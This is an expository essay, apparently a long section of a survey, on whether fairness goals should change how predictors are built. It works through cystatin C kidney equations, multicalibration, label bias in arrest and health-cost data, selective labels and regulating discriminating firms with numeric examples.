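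For Black participants, the two-substance equation without race clearly improves on the 85.1% for the 2009 creatinine equation, which used race. For others, it is slightly better than the earlier 89.5%. A second blood test thus improved accuracy more than knowing the patient's race did. Adding race to the two-substance equation narrowed the gap between the groups' errors only from 3.0 to 1.9. Projected diagnoses also changed less from the 2009 equation, under which 14.3% of Black adults would have chronic kidney disease. The share is 13.9% under the two-substance equation without race and 16.3% under the refitted creatinine equation.

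The evidence from other samples is encouraging but thin. *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US* pooled earlier studies of equations that use both substances and found the same average error, −1.8 (an overestimate, in that paper's notation), for Black and non-Black participants, though the uncertainty range for Black participants was −6.1 to 2.6. In *Cystatin C–Based Equation to Estimate GFR*, Pottel, Björk and colleagues left out sex as well as race and still improved on common equations in European, American and African samples.

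According to *Comparison of three creatinine-based equations to predict adverse outcome*, the cystatin C test costs more than the creatinine test and fewer laboratories offer it. These are the main obstacles to using it. McGovern (2026) notes in *From Equation to Equity* that health systems have adopted even the 2021 creatinine equation unevenly.

Adding variables does not always help this much. Coots and colleagues added family history, waist size, income, health insurance and several other factors to their race-blind diabetes model, and its errors still differed by race. Those factors are only indirect evidence of diabetes, whereas cystatin C reflects how well the kidneys are filtering. The closest equivalent for diabetes is the screening test, which can't be an input because doctors use the model to decide who should have it.

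## Does the argument survive when the predictor is imperfect?

Equity irrelevance and the threshold theorems assume that the predictor gives the true probability of the outcome, or the best estimate that the data allow. Real predictors usually fall short of that because designers choose them from a limited class of models, such as linear formulas, and train them on a limited number of records. Two planners who value the groups differently may then have reason to choose different predictors.

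### Two groups and one feature

Suppose a college has 40 places for 100 applicants from group A and 50 from group B. Half of each group has feature 1 and, independently, half has feature 2. In group A, applicants with feature 1 have a 0.8 chance of success and those without it have a 0.4 chance, while feature 2 makes no difference. In group B, feature 2 determines these chances and feature 1 makes no difference.

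The college wants a very simple predictor, which may use the applicant's group and just one feature.

| | Using feature 1 | Using feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions for group A | 0.8 for 50 applicants, 0.4 for 50 | 0.6 for all 100 |
| Predictions for group B | 0.6 for all 50 | 0.8 for 25 applicants, 0.4 for 25 |
| Mean squared error | 0.213 | 0.227 |

Both predictors are calibrated within each group. The one with feature 1 is more accurate because that feature is informative about the larger group.

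A planner who weights the groups equally should choose feature 1. With feature 1, she fills all 40 places with applicants from A who have a 0.8 chance of success, and expects 32 successes. With feature 2, she would admit the 25 strong applicants from B and 15 unsorted applicants from A, and expect 20 + 9 = 29.

Now suppose the planner values a success in B 1.3 times as much as one in A. With feature 1, an applicant from B is worth 1.3 × 0.6 = 0.78 to her, just less than a strong applicant from A, so she still admits 40 people from A and her class is worth 32. With feature 2, her class is worth 1.3 × 20 + 9 = 35. She should therefore choose feature 2, the less accurate predictor, and the same is true for any weight above 1.15.

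Equity irrelevance fails here because no permitted predictor ranks both groups well. The swap in the 2018 proof still works, so the planner wants the best ranking within each group, but she has to choose which group's ranking to improve.

She could not have found the right predictor just by giving errors about B more weight in training. If each squared error in B counts 1.3 times as much, feature 1 still has the lower total error, and this remains true until the weight reaches 2. The total includes errors about all 100 applicants from A, although she will admit only a few of them.

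If the predictor may use both features, the conflict disappears because the same predictor is best for both planners. This predictor gives 0.8 to 50 applicants from A and 25 from B, and 0.4 to everyone else. The planner with equal weights gets 32, and the other planner gets 1.3 × 20 + 12 = 38. The college could also get this result with one feature per applicant, by using feature 1 for A and feature 2 for B.

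### Correcting a finished model

A similar problem arises when a designer trains a model first and imposes equalized odds afterwards. *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2017) shows that the resulting predictor may perform no better than guessing, even when a fair and accurate rule exists.

In one version of their example, half of a lender's applicants would repay. Of those who would repay, 95% belong to group 1 and 90% have a good credit record. Of those who would default, 95% belong to group 0 and 90% have a bad record. Among repayers and among defaulters, credit record is unrelated to group.

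A model trained to make as few wrong labels as possible will use only the applicant's group, because group predicts the correct label more accurately than the credit record does. It mislabels only 5% of applicants. Hardt and colleagues define a *derived predictor* as one that depends only on the finished model's output and the person's group, possibly with some randomness. Since this model's output depends only on the group, any predictor derived from it has to treat everybody within a group alike. Equalized odds then requires it to treat both groups alike, which makes it wrong half the time. A designer who had imposed equalized odds from the start would have used the credit record, which satisfies the criterion exactly and is wrong only 10% of the time.

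The trouble in this case comes from correcting a label instead of a probability. The probabilities of repayment are:

| | Good record | Bad record |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 99% | 68% |
| Group 0 | 32% | 1% |

A lender with these probabilities could set a threshold of 80% for group 1 and 20% for group 0. Everyone with a good record would get a loan, which is the same rule the direct approach finds. Woodworth and colleagues accept that correction works if the designer starts with the best possible predictor for squared error.

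The second example rules out that solution by restricting the model. If a linear formula may use only one variable, training for squared error again selects group membership, and the corrected predictor has a squared error of 0.25, the same as predicting 50% for everyone. A formula based on the credit record would have satisfied equalized odds with an error of 0.09. As in the college example, the most accurate simple model is a poor starting point for a planner who has a goal besides accuracy.

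Woodworth and colleagues conclude that designers must consider discrimination during training. Their procedure combines the two approaches by training a model under an approximate fairness constraint on one part of the data, then using the rest to correct any remaining discrimination. They also prove that finding the best non-discriminatory yes-or-no classifier is computationally hard, and propose a weaker criterion that is easier to train for.

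These examples show what can happen, but not how often. Group membership rarely predicts the outcome 95% of the time, and modern models are rarely limited to one variable. In Cruz and Hardt's comparison, one model with adjusted thresholds matched a thousand others on each dataset, which suggests that the loss is usually small for tabular data. *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* (2024) reports more mixed results. In-processing could reach higher accuracy, but in most cases it could not make the groups' results as equal as post-processing did. Calibrating the predictor first also made the post-processed decisions fairer, as one would expect from the 2018 thesis.

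### Training for the decision

The same question arises in business problems unrelated to fairness. A firm usually predicts demand or prices first and then optimizes its decision, an approach called *predict-then-optimize*. *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"* (Elmachtoub and Grigas, 2017) instead trains the predictor to reduce the loss from the resulting decisions, which is now called *decision-focused learning*.

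A bank that lends above an 82% chance of repayment can lose more from a small prediction error than from a large one. If it predicts 95% for a customer whose true probability is 85%, the error is ten points, but the customer gets the loan either way. If it predicts 81% for a customer whose true probability is 83%, the error is two points, but the bank turns down a loan worth $50 more in expectation than its alternative. So a model that cannot be accurate everywhere should be accurate near the cut-off.

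A planner's welfare weights affect her decisions, so they also affect a predictor trained this way. In the college example, decision-focused training would select feature 1 for the planner with equal weights and feature 2 for the other planner.

Whether this training helps depends on how wrong the model is. *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation* (Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, 2023) compares the two approaches by their *regret*, the loss relative to the best possible decision. If the class of models includes the true one and there are enough data, estimating first gives lower regret, because maximum-likelihood estimation then finds the parameters as precisely as large samples allow, and more precise parameters lead to better decisions. If the class does not include the true model, estimating first gives higher regret.

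Taken literally, this result would favor decision-focused training in nearly every real case, because few models are exactly right. *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization* (Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, 2025) shows that the advantage shifts gradually as misspecification increases, and that estimating first can still be better at avoiding large losses when the model is nearly right. Both papers analyze smooth decisions, such as how much stock to order, so their theorems do not directly apply to yes-or-no decisions about people.

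Wang and Chen (2026) tested the idea on a fairness goal in *End-to-End Fairness Optimization with Fair Decision-Focused Learning*. They used records of 48,784 patients, 11.4% of them Black, and constructed each patient's benefit from care using their chronic conditions and avoidable medical costs. A predictor estimated this benefit from 147 other features. A planner then divided a limited budget among 5,000 patients at a time to maximize a welfare score that gives priority to people and groups with less benefit. The table shows regret as a share of the best achievable welfare score.

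| Model | Trained for accuracy only | Best method that also trained for the decision | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.193 | 0.130 | 33% |
| Small neural network | 0.155 | 0.129 | 17% |
| Larger neural network | 0.139 | 0.129 | 7% |

The gain shrinks as the model becomes more flexible, which fits the theory. It also depends on how strongly the planner favors the worse off. When Wang and Chen weakened that preference, the gain disappeared, and some decision-focused methods did worse than training for accuracy.

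Training for the decision alone was risky too. With the linear model, it gave a regret of 0.229, worse than ignoring the decision during training. With the larger network, regret was low, but the mean squared error of the predictions more than doubled, which would make them much less useful for any other purpose. Training for both accuracy and the decision removed most of that error without raising regret.

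Wang and Chen also tried penalizing differences between the groups' prediction errors. In a simulation with three resources and noisier data for one group, adding the penalty to ordinary training cut the gap in errors by more than a third, from 0.228 to 0.142. But regret rose slightly, from 0.215 to 0.228, so the allocation did not become fairer.

### When the predictions satisfy the constraint but the outcomes do not

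A planner who leaves the predictor alone and imposes fairness on the decision can check the fairness constraint only against predicted outcomes. In *Fairness under Prediction Error in Predict-then-Optimize Pipelines*, Osei measures how far the true outcomes depart from that constraint.

Suppose the planner has one unit of aid to divide between two people, one from each group, and wants them to benefit equally. She predicts that a full unit would be worth 50 to either person, so she gives each half. If the true values are 40 and 60, one person gains 20 and the other 30.

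For a larger test, Osei trained a model to predict income from census data without using race, and treated a person's income as the value of a full share. The budget covered 30% of the population. With no fairness constraint, the average benefit was $19,112 lower for Black Californians than for white Californians. A constraint that made the predicted benefits equal still left a true gap of $6,577, about 34% of the original. In Texas, 36% of the gap remained.

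In Osei's simulations, the true gap grew with the size of the prediction errors and then levelled off. Increasing the population from 500 to 8,000 did not shrink the gap on average. But the simulations fixed the size of the errors, so the larger population did not improve the predictions. The result therefore does not rule out that more training data would help.

The gap persists because the predictions are miscalibrated within groups. If people in each group with a given predicted income earn that amount on average, then any allocation based on group and predicted income will, on average, deliver the benefits the planner expects, however uncertain the individual predictions are. A model that cannot use race probably overestimates the incomes of many Black respondents. Including race would be the natural remedy under the 2018 thesis, but Osei does not test it.

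### Calibration in many groups at once

Calibration within two groups is not always enough, since both one-feature predictors in the college example had it. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) introduced multicalibration, which is calibration within many overlapping groups. Any recorded characteristics can define a group, such as women under 30 with no credit history.

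A common measure of the multicalibration error of a predictor f is

max over groups g of Σ_v | E[ g(x) · 1{f(x) = v} · (v − y) ] |,

where g(x) is 1 for members of the group and 0 for everyone else, y is the outcome, and the sum runs over the possible scores v. For each group, it compares each score with the average outcome of the members who received it, and adds up the differences in proportion to the number of people. The group with the largest total sets the error.

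A designer can reduce this error by a series of repairs.

1. Start with any predictor.
2. Look for a group whose members with a certain score have an average outcome that differs from that score by some amount d.
3. Shift the scores of those people by d.
4. Repeat until no large differences remain.

A repair that affects a share m of the population lowers the mean squared error by m · d². The error cannot fall below zero, so the process has to end.

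Suppose the college starts with the predictor that uses only feature 1, which gives everyone in group B a score of 0.6. Among the people with that score, those with feature 2 succeed 80% of the time and the others 40%. Two repairs correct this and produce the predictor that uses both features, which was best for both planners.

### One predictor for many goals

The repaired predictor works for more than one planner, and *Omnipredictors* (Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues, 2021) shows that this is true more generally. The paper starts with a class of rules C, such as all linear rules, and a set of possible goals. For each goal, a simple formula turns an *omnipredictor*'s predictions into decisions that do almost as well as the best rule in C for that goal. The designer does not need to know the goal when training the predictor, or go back to the data when the goal changes.

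Gopalan and colleagues prove that a predictor multicalibrated with respect to C is an omnipredictor for all goals that are convex and not too steep, which include most standard training losses. The guarantee can fail for non-convex goals. They also point out that an omnipredictor may have to be more complex than any rule in C, just as the repaired college predictor had to use both features. The guarantee therefore doesn't help a college that insists on using a single feature.

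The original result did not cover fairness constraints or budgets. A formula that uses only one person's prediction cannot determine whether there are enough places, because that depends on everyone else. Hu, Livni-Navon and colleagues (2022), in *Omnipredictors for Constrained Optimization*, solve this by treating the predictions as the true probabilities. The planner simulates outcomes from them and looks for the best decision rule that satisfies her constraints in the simulated population. She needs data on people's characteristics but no new data on outcomes.

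The argument still holds for limited budgets, demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds, as long as the designer knows in advance which groups the constraints will refer to. The predictor must be calibrated within each group. For every decision rule in C, it must also be right on average about the members of each group whom that rule would select, which is weaker than full multicalibration.

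*Multicalibrated Regression for Downstream Fairness* (Globus-Harris, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) reaches a similar result for yes-or-no decisions and is the most direct reply to Woodworth and colleagues. It shows that a suitably multicalibrated predictor can be corrected after training to be about as accurate as the best fair model in a chosen class. Training the predictor takes about as much data and computation as solving one fairness-constrained problem, and the designer can then reuse it for many others. The method also handles overlapping groups, such as women and Black applicants. With ten such groups, setting a threshold for each combination might require 1,024 thresholds, but the paper's rule uses ten numbers. Globus-Harris and colleagues tested the method on census data from Pennsylvania and call the results preliminary.

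They conclude that even a designer who wants equal error rates should not necessarily train for them. A multicalibrated predictor keeps the information she would need if she later tightened, dropped or replaced the constraint.

All these guarantees are relative to the class C and to the recorded data. If the college had never recorded feature 2, no repair could recover it, and the two planners would still disagree about which feature to record.

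### How much data it takes

Multicalibration needs more data than ordinary calibration. According to *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026), getting the error below ε takes roughly 1/ε³ records, compared with 1/ε² for calibration over the whole population. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, an error of 0.01 takes a million records instead of 10,000, and halving the error takes eight times as many records instead of four times as many.

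The higher figure applies when the number of groups grows, even slowly, as the permitted error shrinks. If the number of groups is fixed, the designer can divide the population into cells of people who belong to exactly the same groups and predict the average outcome in each cell. The number of records needed is then proportional to 1/ε² again, but ten groups can produce 1,024 cells, and each needs enough records.

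Until recently, the methods that achieved the 1/ε³ rate produced randomized predictors, so two applicants with identical records could get different predictions. Noarov and Roth (2026), in *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction*, point out that this fits badly with a criterion meant to make predictions trustworthy. They give a deterministic method that achieves the same rate. The best earlier deterministic method needed about 1/ε⁶ records.

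A planner who only wants good decisions needs less. *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction* (2025) shows how to train an omnipredictor with about as many records as it takes to train for a single goal. *Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses* (2025) argues that one of the usual routes, through calibration, is harder than omniprediction itself and requires more data. Noarov and Roth show that about 1/ε² records are enough for an omnipredictor that does not randomize. Keeping the predictor separate from the goal therefore requires little extra data, at least in theory.

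### Is accuracy in every subgroup a fairness demand?

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proposed multicalibration as a protection against discrimination. It is still compatible with the 2018 thesis, because the true probabilities satisfy it for every possible group and each repair makes the predictor more accurate. Even a planner who did not care about fairness would accept the repairs if they required no extra resources.

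Somebody still has to choose which groups to include and how much error to allow. The usual measure weights each group's error by the group's size. With an error limit of 0.01, predictions could be off by an average of 50 percentage points for a group that makes up 2% of the population, but by at most two points for a group that makes up half of it. To give the smaller group the same protection, the designer has to set a stricter limit for it and probably collect more records from its members.

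A planner who gives that group extra weight has more reason to pay for this than one who does not. To that extent, her concern for fairness does change the estimator. It affects which errors she works hardest to remove, but gives her no reason to make a prediction less accurate when she could improve it at no cost. (Whether designers owe a group accurate predictions as a matter of justice is a separate moral question.)

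In the college example, if the college already uses feature 1, adding feature 2 leaves the value of the class at 32 for the planner who weights the groups equally, but raises it from 32 to 38 for the planner who gives group B a weight of 1.3.

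## What if the outcome in the data is itself biased?

A planner can check a predictor's accuracy only against the outcomes in her records, which may not be the ones she cares about. Courts record arrests instead of crimes, and insurers record spending instead of illness. If the records distort the outcome of interest more for one group than for another, a predictor can match them perfectly and still mislead her. Researchers call this problem *label bias*, where the label is the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict.

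### Three sources of a gap

The decomposition that Gans uses comes from the shorter 2020 paper by Rambachan and colleagues, who treat the measured outcome as the outcome of interest plus a measurement error:

gap in predictions = gap in base rates + gap in measurement error + gap in estimation error.

Estimation error is the difference between a group's average prediction and its average measured outcome. Suppose a court predicts which defendants will have a new arrest:

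| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 50% | 55% | 5 points |
| Have a new arrest | 25% | 35% | 10 points |
| Average prediction | 24% | 37% | 13 points |

Arrests understate reoffending by 25 points in group A and 20 in group B, which adds 5 points to the gap between the groups. The predictor adds 3 more because it underestimates the arrest rate by 1 point for A and overestimates it by 2 for B. Of the 13-point gap in predictions, 5 points therefore come from a difference in reoffending, 5 from policing and 3 from estimation error.

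The court can find the 3 points by comparing its predictions with its arrest records. But it cannot tell from those records how much of the other 10 points comes from crime and how much from policing, because they leave out every crime that led to no arrest. So the court also cannot tell how much of the gap a better measure of crime would remove.

### Ranking people by a biased outcome

Kleinberg and colleagues argued in 2018 that a predictor trained on a biased outcome can still rank people correctly, as long as those with a higher risk of the measured outcome also have a higher risk of the true one. If the police caught the same share of reoffenders throughout group B, the defendants in that group most likely to be arrested again would also be the most likely to reoffend. The predictions for group B would all be too low, but the court could correct for that by using a lower threshold for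 the group.

This breaks down when the bias varies within a group. Suppose half of group B lives in a heavily policed area and half in a lightly policed one:

| | Heavily policed area | Lightly policed area |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 50% | 60% |
| Share of reoffenders arrested | 80% | 50% |
| Have a new arrest | 40% | 30% |

If the court must detain 50 of 100 defendants from group B, a perfect predictor of arrests will lead it to detain the 50 from the heavily policed area, 25 of whom would have reoffended. Detaining the other 50 would have stopped 30 reoffenders. A separate threshold for group B does not help, because the predictor ranks the defendants within the group in the wrong order.

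### Correcting the predictions afterwards

In the longer 2020 paper by Rambachan and colleagues, the planner starts with beliefs about how the measured outcome relates to the outcome of interest. The planner may believe that the measured outcome is biased against one group, and the paper does not assume that the two outcomes move together.

Under Proposition 2, she should ignore the training data altogether only if she believes that the average measured outcomes contain no information about the average true ones. Any other relationship makes the data useful, even a negative one, since she could then reverse the ranking. An employer who knows that performance reviews are biased should still use them if they contain some information about productivity.

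Proposition 3 describes how she should use the data. Let θ be the average outcome of interest for people with certain characteristics, m their average measured outcome, and f an estimate of m that becomes exact as the records accumulate. With enough records,

her beliefs about θ given all the data ≈ her beliefs about θ if m equals f.

She can therefore predict the measured outcome as accurately as possible and correct the prediction afterwards. In the example, a court that knows the arrest rates can divide 40% by 0.8 and 30% by 0.5. This gives the true probabilities of 50% and 60%, so the court detains the right people.

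But the correction has to be roughly right. If the court believes that the police catch 70% of reoffenders in the heavily policed area and 60% in the other, it will estimate risks of 57% and 50% and still detain the wrong people. It ranks the two areas correctly only if it believes that the police are more than a third more likely to catch a reoffender in the heavily policed area.

### When an extra input does harm

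Without any correction, the court would do better if its predictor ignored the neighborhood. Everyone in group B would then have a predicted arrest rate of 35%, and the court would have to draw lots.

| Predictor | Reoffenders among the 50 detained |
|---|---|
| Uses neighborhood, no correction | 25 |
| Ignores neighborhood | 27.5 on average |
| Uses neighborhood, correct adjustment | 30 |

Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, prove a general version of this result. Compare people who are alike on all the inputs a model already has. Let V be how much an added input makes their predictions vary, and C the covariance between those predictions and the true outcome. Adding the input changes the mean squared error for the true outcome by

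V − 2C.

If the records are unbiased, C equals V and the error falls. If C is less than half of V, the error rises, even though the model predicts the measured outcome better. In the court example, V is 0.0025 and C is −0.0025, so adding neighborhood raises the squared error by 0.0075.

The covariance is negative in the example because people in the heavily policed area are less likely to reoffend. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues explain that this might happen among defendants with the same number of past arrests because it takes fewer crimes to build up a given arrest record where there are more police. The same record is therefore evidence of less crime there.

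They tested the idea on 25,918 felony cases from a large American county. One model used age and past arrests, and the other also used whether the arrest was made in a heavily policed area. Since nobody knew who had really reoffended, the researchers simulated reoffending under a range of assumptions. The smaller model did better if people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to reoffend than otherwise similar people, and the larger model did better if they were sufficiently more likely to reoffend.

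This undermines the advice to give a predictor every available input, at least when the planner will not correct the predictor's output. But it does not show that fairness is a reason to change the predictor, because a court that cared only about preventing crime would have the same reason to leave neighborhood out of the inputs.

### Where would the beliefs come from?

Rambachan and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the planner cannot learn from the training data how the measured and true outcomes are related. More arrest records will improve her estimate of arrests, but she cannot use them to work out how many crimes the police missed. Two planners with the same records and the same welfare weights may therefore rank defendants differently because they disagree about policing. Under the theorem, this is a disagreement about facts, but in practice it may be hard to separate from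 a disagreement about fairness.

Outside evidence can narrow the disagreement. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues cite researchers who compared drug arrests in Seattle with surveys and direct observation, and others who compared speeding tickets with mobile phone movements. *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (2024) builds such evidence into the model, for example using public health research to allow for undiagnosed diabetes.

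For many crimes, estimates of the racial gap in arrests vary widely. Cofone (2025), in *The Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff Myth in AI*, cites criminologists who estimate that Black suspects are more than twice as likely to be arrested as white suspects, and others who put the gap at 9% to 22%. A court could reach quite different rankings depending on which estimate it used.

Another option is to replace the missing evidence with assumptions. Zhang, Ying and Miao (2026), in *Identifying the desert decision rule to assess and achieve fairness*, study biased records of decisions, such as who got a job. They want to recover the *desert decision*, the one each person deserved given their actions, efforts or abilities. They show that the records reveal the probability of a favorable desert decision if, among other conditions:

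- people with the same relevant characteristics are equally likely to deserve the job, whatever their group;
- no member of the disadvantaged group gets a job they don't deserve, and no member of the advantaged group is denied one they do;
- some recorded characteristic helps predict who deserves the job but does not affect how much discrimination a person faces.

Nobody can check these conditions directly, because nobody observes what people deserve. Zhang and colleagues therefore provide ways to test how much the results change when the conditions fail. The condition about equal desert is especially strong, since it assumes that group membership carries no extra information about the outcome of interest.

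### Health costs as a stand-in for illness

A well-known case of label bias comes from American health care, where researchers had data on both the measured outcome and something much closer to the outcome of interest. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a commercial algorithm that helps health systems choose patients for extra care. According to Chicago Booth Review, patients above the 97th percentile of the algorithm's risk score automatically qualified for the program, and those above the 55th were referred to their doctor for consideration.

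The researchers compared the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients with their health records. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* reports that, among patients with very high scores, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than white patients. Black patients made up 17.7% of those who automatically qualified. If Black and white patients with the same score had been equally ill, that share would have been 46.5%.

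The algorithm predicted the cost of care about equally well for Black and white patients, so a test of calibration on costs would have shown few problems. But Black patients had less access to care, so the health system spent less on them than on equally sick white patients. In the decomposition, this mismatch between cost and sickness is measurement error.

Obermeyer and colleagues took their findings to the manufacturer, which confirmed them on national data from more than 3.5 million patients. Together they developed a new target that combined predicted costs with predicted chronic conditions. They measured the bias by counting how many more chronic conditions Black patients had than white patients with the same scores. The new target cut this excess by 84%, from nearly 50,000 conditions to about 8,000, according to PBS's *Widely used algorithm for follow up care in hospitals is racially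 biased* (Chicago Booth Review gives 86%).

Keeping the cost predictor but lowering the threshold for Black patients would have enrolled more of them, but it would still have favored those with the highest expected costs, who were not necessarily the sickest. Making the predictor group-aware could even have backfired. If Black patients cost less than white patients in equally poor health, a cost model that uses race will tend to give them lower scores.

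Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tested a related change on a synthetic version of the same data. They trained two models to predict costs, one with 150 inputs and one with 128. The smaller model used only current health and left out past costs and demographic information, including race. At every program size, selecting patients with the smaller model enrolled more Black patients and more patients who would have at least three chronic illnesses the next year. The study removed all 22 inputs at once, so it does not show how much of the gain came from leaving out race.

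### Is a new target a change for the sake of fairness?

The 2018 thesis rules out changes to the estimator that a planner makes because she values the groups differently. Switching from costs to illness also changes the estimator, but a planner who weighted Black and white patients equally and wanted to help the sickest would have made the same switch. In that sense, the new target corrected a mistake about what to estimate, and the disparity shrank as a result.

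That defense assumes that health was the goal all along. Rambachan and colleagues suggest that the designers may have wanted to predict health and chosen costs for convenience, or that costs may have been the right outcome for hospitals and insurers, though not for society. An insurer that wants to save money gets a less useful predictor when it switches from predicting costs to predicting illness. The dispute then is over whose goal the algorithm should serve, and equity irrelevance cannot settle it because the result assumes that everyone agrees on the outcome.

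Fairness may also influence the choice of target when several seem reasonable. A hospital could measure health by chronic conditions, severe complications or avoidable hospital costs, and each measure would favor different patients. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* compares chronic conditions, avoidable costs and total costs as targets, and reports that a sample of 1,024 patients was enough to identify the least biased one. Even the count of chronic conditions may understate the needs of people who rarely see a doctor, because a condition counts only after a doctor diagnoses it.

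If a planner cannot tell which measure is closest to need, she may reasonably choose between them based on her concern for a group. She would then be changing the estimator for fairness, but without giving up any accuracy she could identify.

Cofone goes further and calls the trade-off between fairness and accuracy a myth, because accuracy is always relative to "an arbitrarily chosen output variable". A hiring model may be good at predicting who resembles past hires but bad at predicting who would do the job well. A fairness constraint could improve its predictions of job performance even while making it worse at identifying people who resemble past hires.

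Whether a fairness constraint makes predictions more accurate depends on where the gap between the groups comes from. In the court example, the predicted gap is 13 points and the true one is 5. Forcing the groups' average predictions to be equal would bring the gap to zero, which is closer to the truth. But if arrests had measured crime perfectly, the true gap would have been 10 points, and the same constraint would have moved the predictions further from it. The constraint would not correct the order within group B in either case. So a fairness constraint can improve accuracy when the labels are biased, but only someone who knows the bias can tell whether it has, and that person could correct the predictions directly.

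Cofone also argues that criteria such as equalized odds cannot conflict with accuracy, because they are themselves about error rates. That does not follow, because a designer can equalize error rates by making predictions worse for one group. The lender in Hardt and colleagues' study lost about a fifth of its profit under equalized odds.

Cofone's central point is compatible with the 2018 thesis that estimators should be accurate about the outcome of interest. But it is an objection to studies that measure the downsides of fairness only by the recorded outcome, such as those that use arrests to estimate extra crime.

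### When some outcomes are missing

Records can also mislead even when every recorded outcome is correct. A bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them, and a court learns whether defendants return for trial only if it releases them. This problem, called *selective labels*, violates the 2020 paper's assumption that the training data are a random sample of the people the planner will screen.

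Past discrimination can make the group it harmed look safer in the data. Suppose half the defendants in each racial group have family support, which judges can see but which is missing from the records. Defendants with support miss court 10% of the time, and those without it 30%. Judges release all white defendants but only the Black defendants with support. In the records, 20% of released white defendants and 10% of released Black defendants miss court, so a group-aware predictor will rate Black defendants as safer, although the true rate is 20% in both groups.

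Rambachan and colleagues call this a reversal of bias. When decision-makers see things that the records omit, harsher discrimination against a group can lead to a predictor that is more favorable to that group. A court that relied on this predictor would underestimate the risk of releasing Black defendants who lack family support. A model trained to imitate the judges' decisions, by contrast, would learn to detain Black defendants more often.

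Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, work out what analysts can still learn from such data about the trade-off between fairness and accuracy. Analysts can recover the whole trade-off if selected and unselected people with the same recorded characteristics have the same average outcome, and if every kind of person had some chance of selection. They do this by giving more weight to people with recorded outcomes if decision-makers seldom selected people like them. The family-support example violates the first condition, because judges used information that predicts the outcome and is missing from the records.

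Even without assumptions about how people were selected, the data can show that some rules are worse than they need to be. Suppose a bank's current rule rejects 100 applicants with certain characteristics from each of two equally large groups. Earlier loan officers lent to 60 of each 100, and 55 of those 60 repaid. Nobody knows whether the other 40 would have repaid.

The assumption most favorable to the current rule is that all 40 would have defaulted. Rejecting everyone is then wrong about 55 people in each group, while lending to everyone is wrong about 45, the 5 known defaulters and the 40 unknown applicants. Lending therefore makes at least ten fewer mistakes per group, whatever the missing outcomes are, and the gap in selection rates stays the same. If only 45 of the 60 had repaid, then under the same assumption rejecting everyone would have been wrong about 45 people and lending to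 everyone about 55, so we could not have used the data to rule out the current rule.

Liu and colleagues prove that this approach works in general for yes-or-no outcomes when accuracy means few wrong decisions and fairness means demographic parity. They fill in each missing outcome so that the current rule is right, then look for another rule that still does better. If one exists, they can construct a single alternative that makes fewer mistakes in both groups whatever the missing outcomes are, without widening the gap in selection rates. Demographic parity makes this easier because it depends only on decisions, while equalized odds would also depend on the missing outcomes.

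The method requires some recorded successes and failures among every kind of applicant, so it does not work for kinds of applicants that nobody has ever selected. A bank can learn about them only by lending to some of them. The thresholds it sets today therefore also determine which outcomes it can use to train its next predictor.

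## What if those who decide do not want fairness, or may not use group thresholds?

Under the 2018 thesis, the predictor supplies accurate probabilities and the decision rule handles fairness. This works only if whoever controls the rule values fairness and is allowed to set different thresholds for different groups. Many employers and lenders do not want to set such thresholds, and American law often forbids it.

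### Firms that discriminate

In the second half of their longer 2020 paper, Rambachan and colleagues replace the planner with a regulator who oversees a market of firms. Some firms value good workers from both groups equally, while others value those from group B less. Each firm has its own beliefs about which characteristics predict good work. The regulator doesn't know which firms discriminate or what any of them believes. She can only tell firms which characteristics they may use.

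Suppose a firm has 200 jobs and 400 applicants. A certificate predicts success in the job, and an applicant's address does not. A discriminating firm counts a success from group B as half a success.

| Applicants | Number | From group B | Chance of success | Value to the discriminating firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North, certificate | 150 | 10% | 0.8 | 0.76 |
| North, no certificate | 50 | 10% | 0.6 | 0.57 |
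| South, certificate | 50 | 90% | 0.8 | 0.44 |
| South, no certificate | 150 | 90% | 0.6 | 0.33 |

A fair firm would hire the 200 people with certificates, 60 of them from group B. If the regulator bans only the use of group membership, the discriminating firm uses addresses instead. It hires all 200 northerners, only 20 of whom are from group B, and gives up ten expected successes by doing so. If the regulator bans addresses too, the firm can distinguish people only by certificate. It values certificate holders at 0.68 and everyone else at 0.39, so it hires the same people as the fair firm.

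But another firm may have a good reason to use addresses, for instance if its workers have to reach a remote site before dawn. A longer list of permitted characteristics lets honest firms predict better but also gives discriminating firms more ways to screen people out. Rambachan and colleagues call this the flexibility trade-off. Because one list has to serve the whole market, some discrimination remains even under the best list if the discriminating firms' preferences are strong enough to change their rankings.

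The trade-off disappears if firms use algorithms and must disclose the training data, the training procedure and the decision rule. The regulator can then check whether a characteristic, such as address, predicts good work at a particular firm. She allows every characteristic that predicts good work there and bans the rest, along with group membership. In the model, discrimination falls to zero. Disclosing the decision rule alone achieves nothing, because the regulator would see that a firm uses addresses but not whether they predict good work.

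Rambachan and colleagues extend the case for accurate prediction to firms that don't want fairness, with one large exception. The planner in the first half of their paper gives the predictor group membership, but the regulator in the second half forbids it. The ban does no harm in their model because they assume that people with the same relevant characteristics do equally well whatever their group. That was not true in the college records Kleinberg and colleagues studied, so a ban there would make predictions worse.

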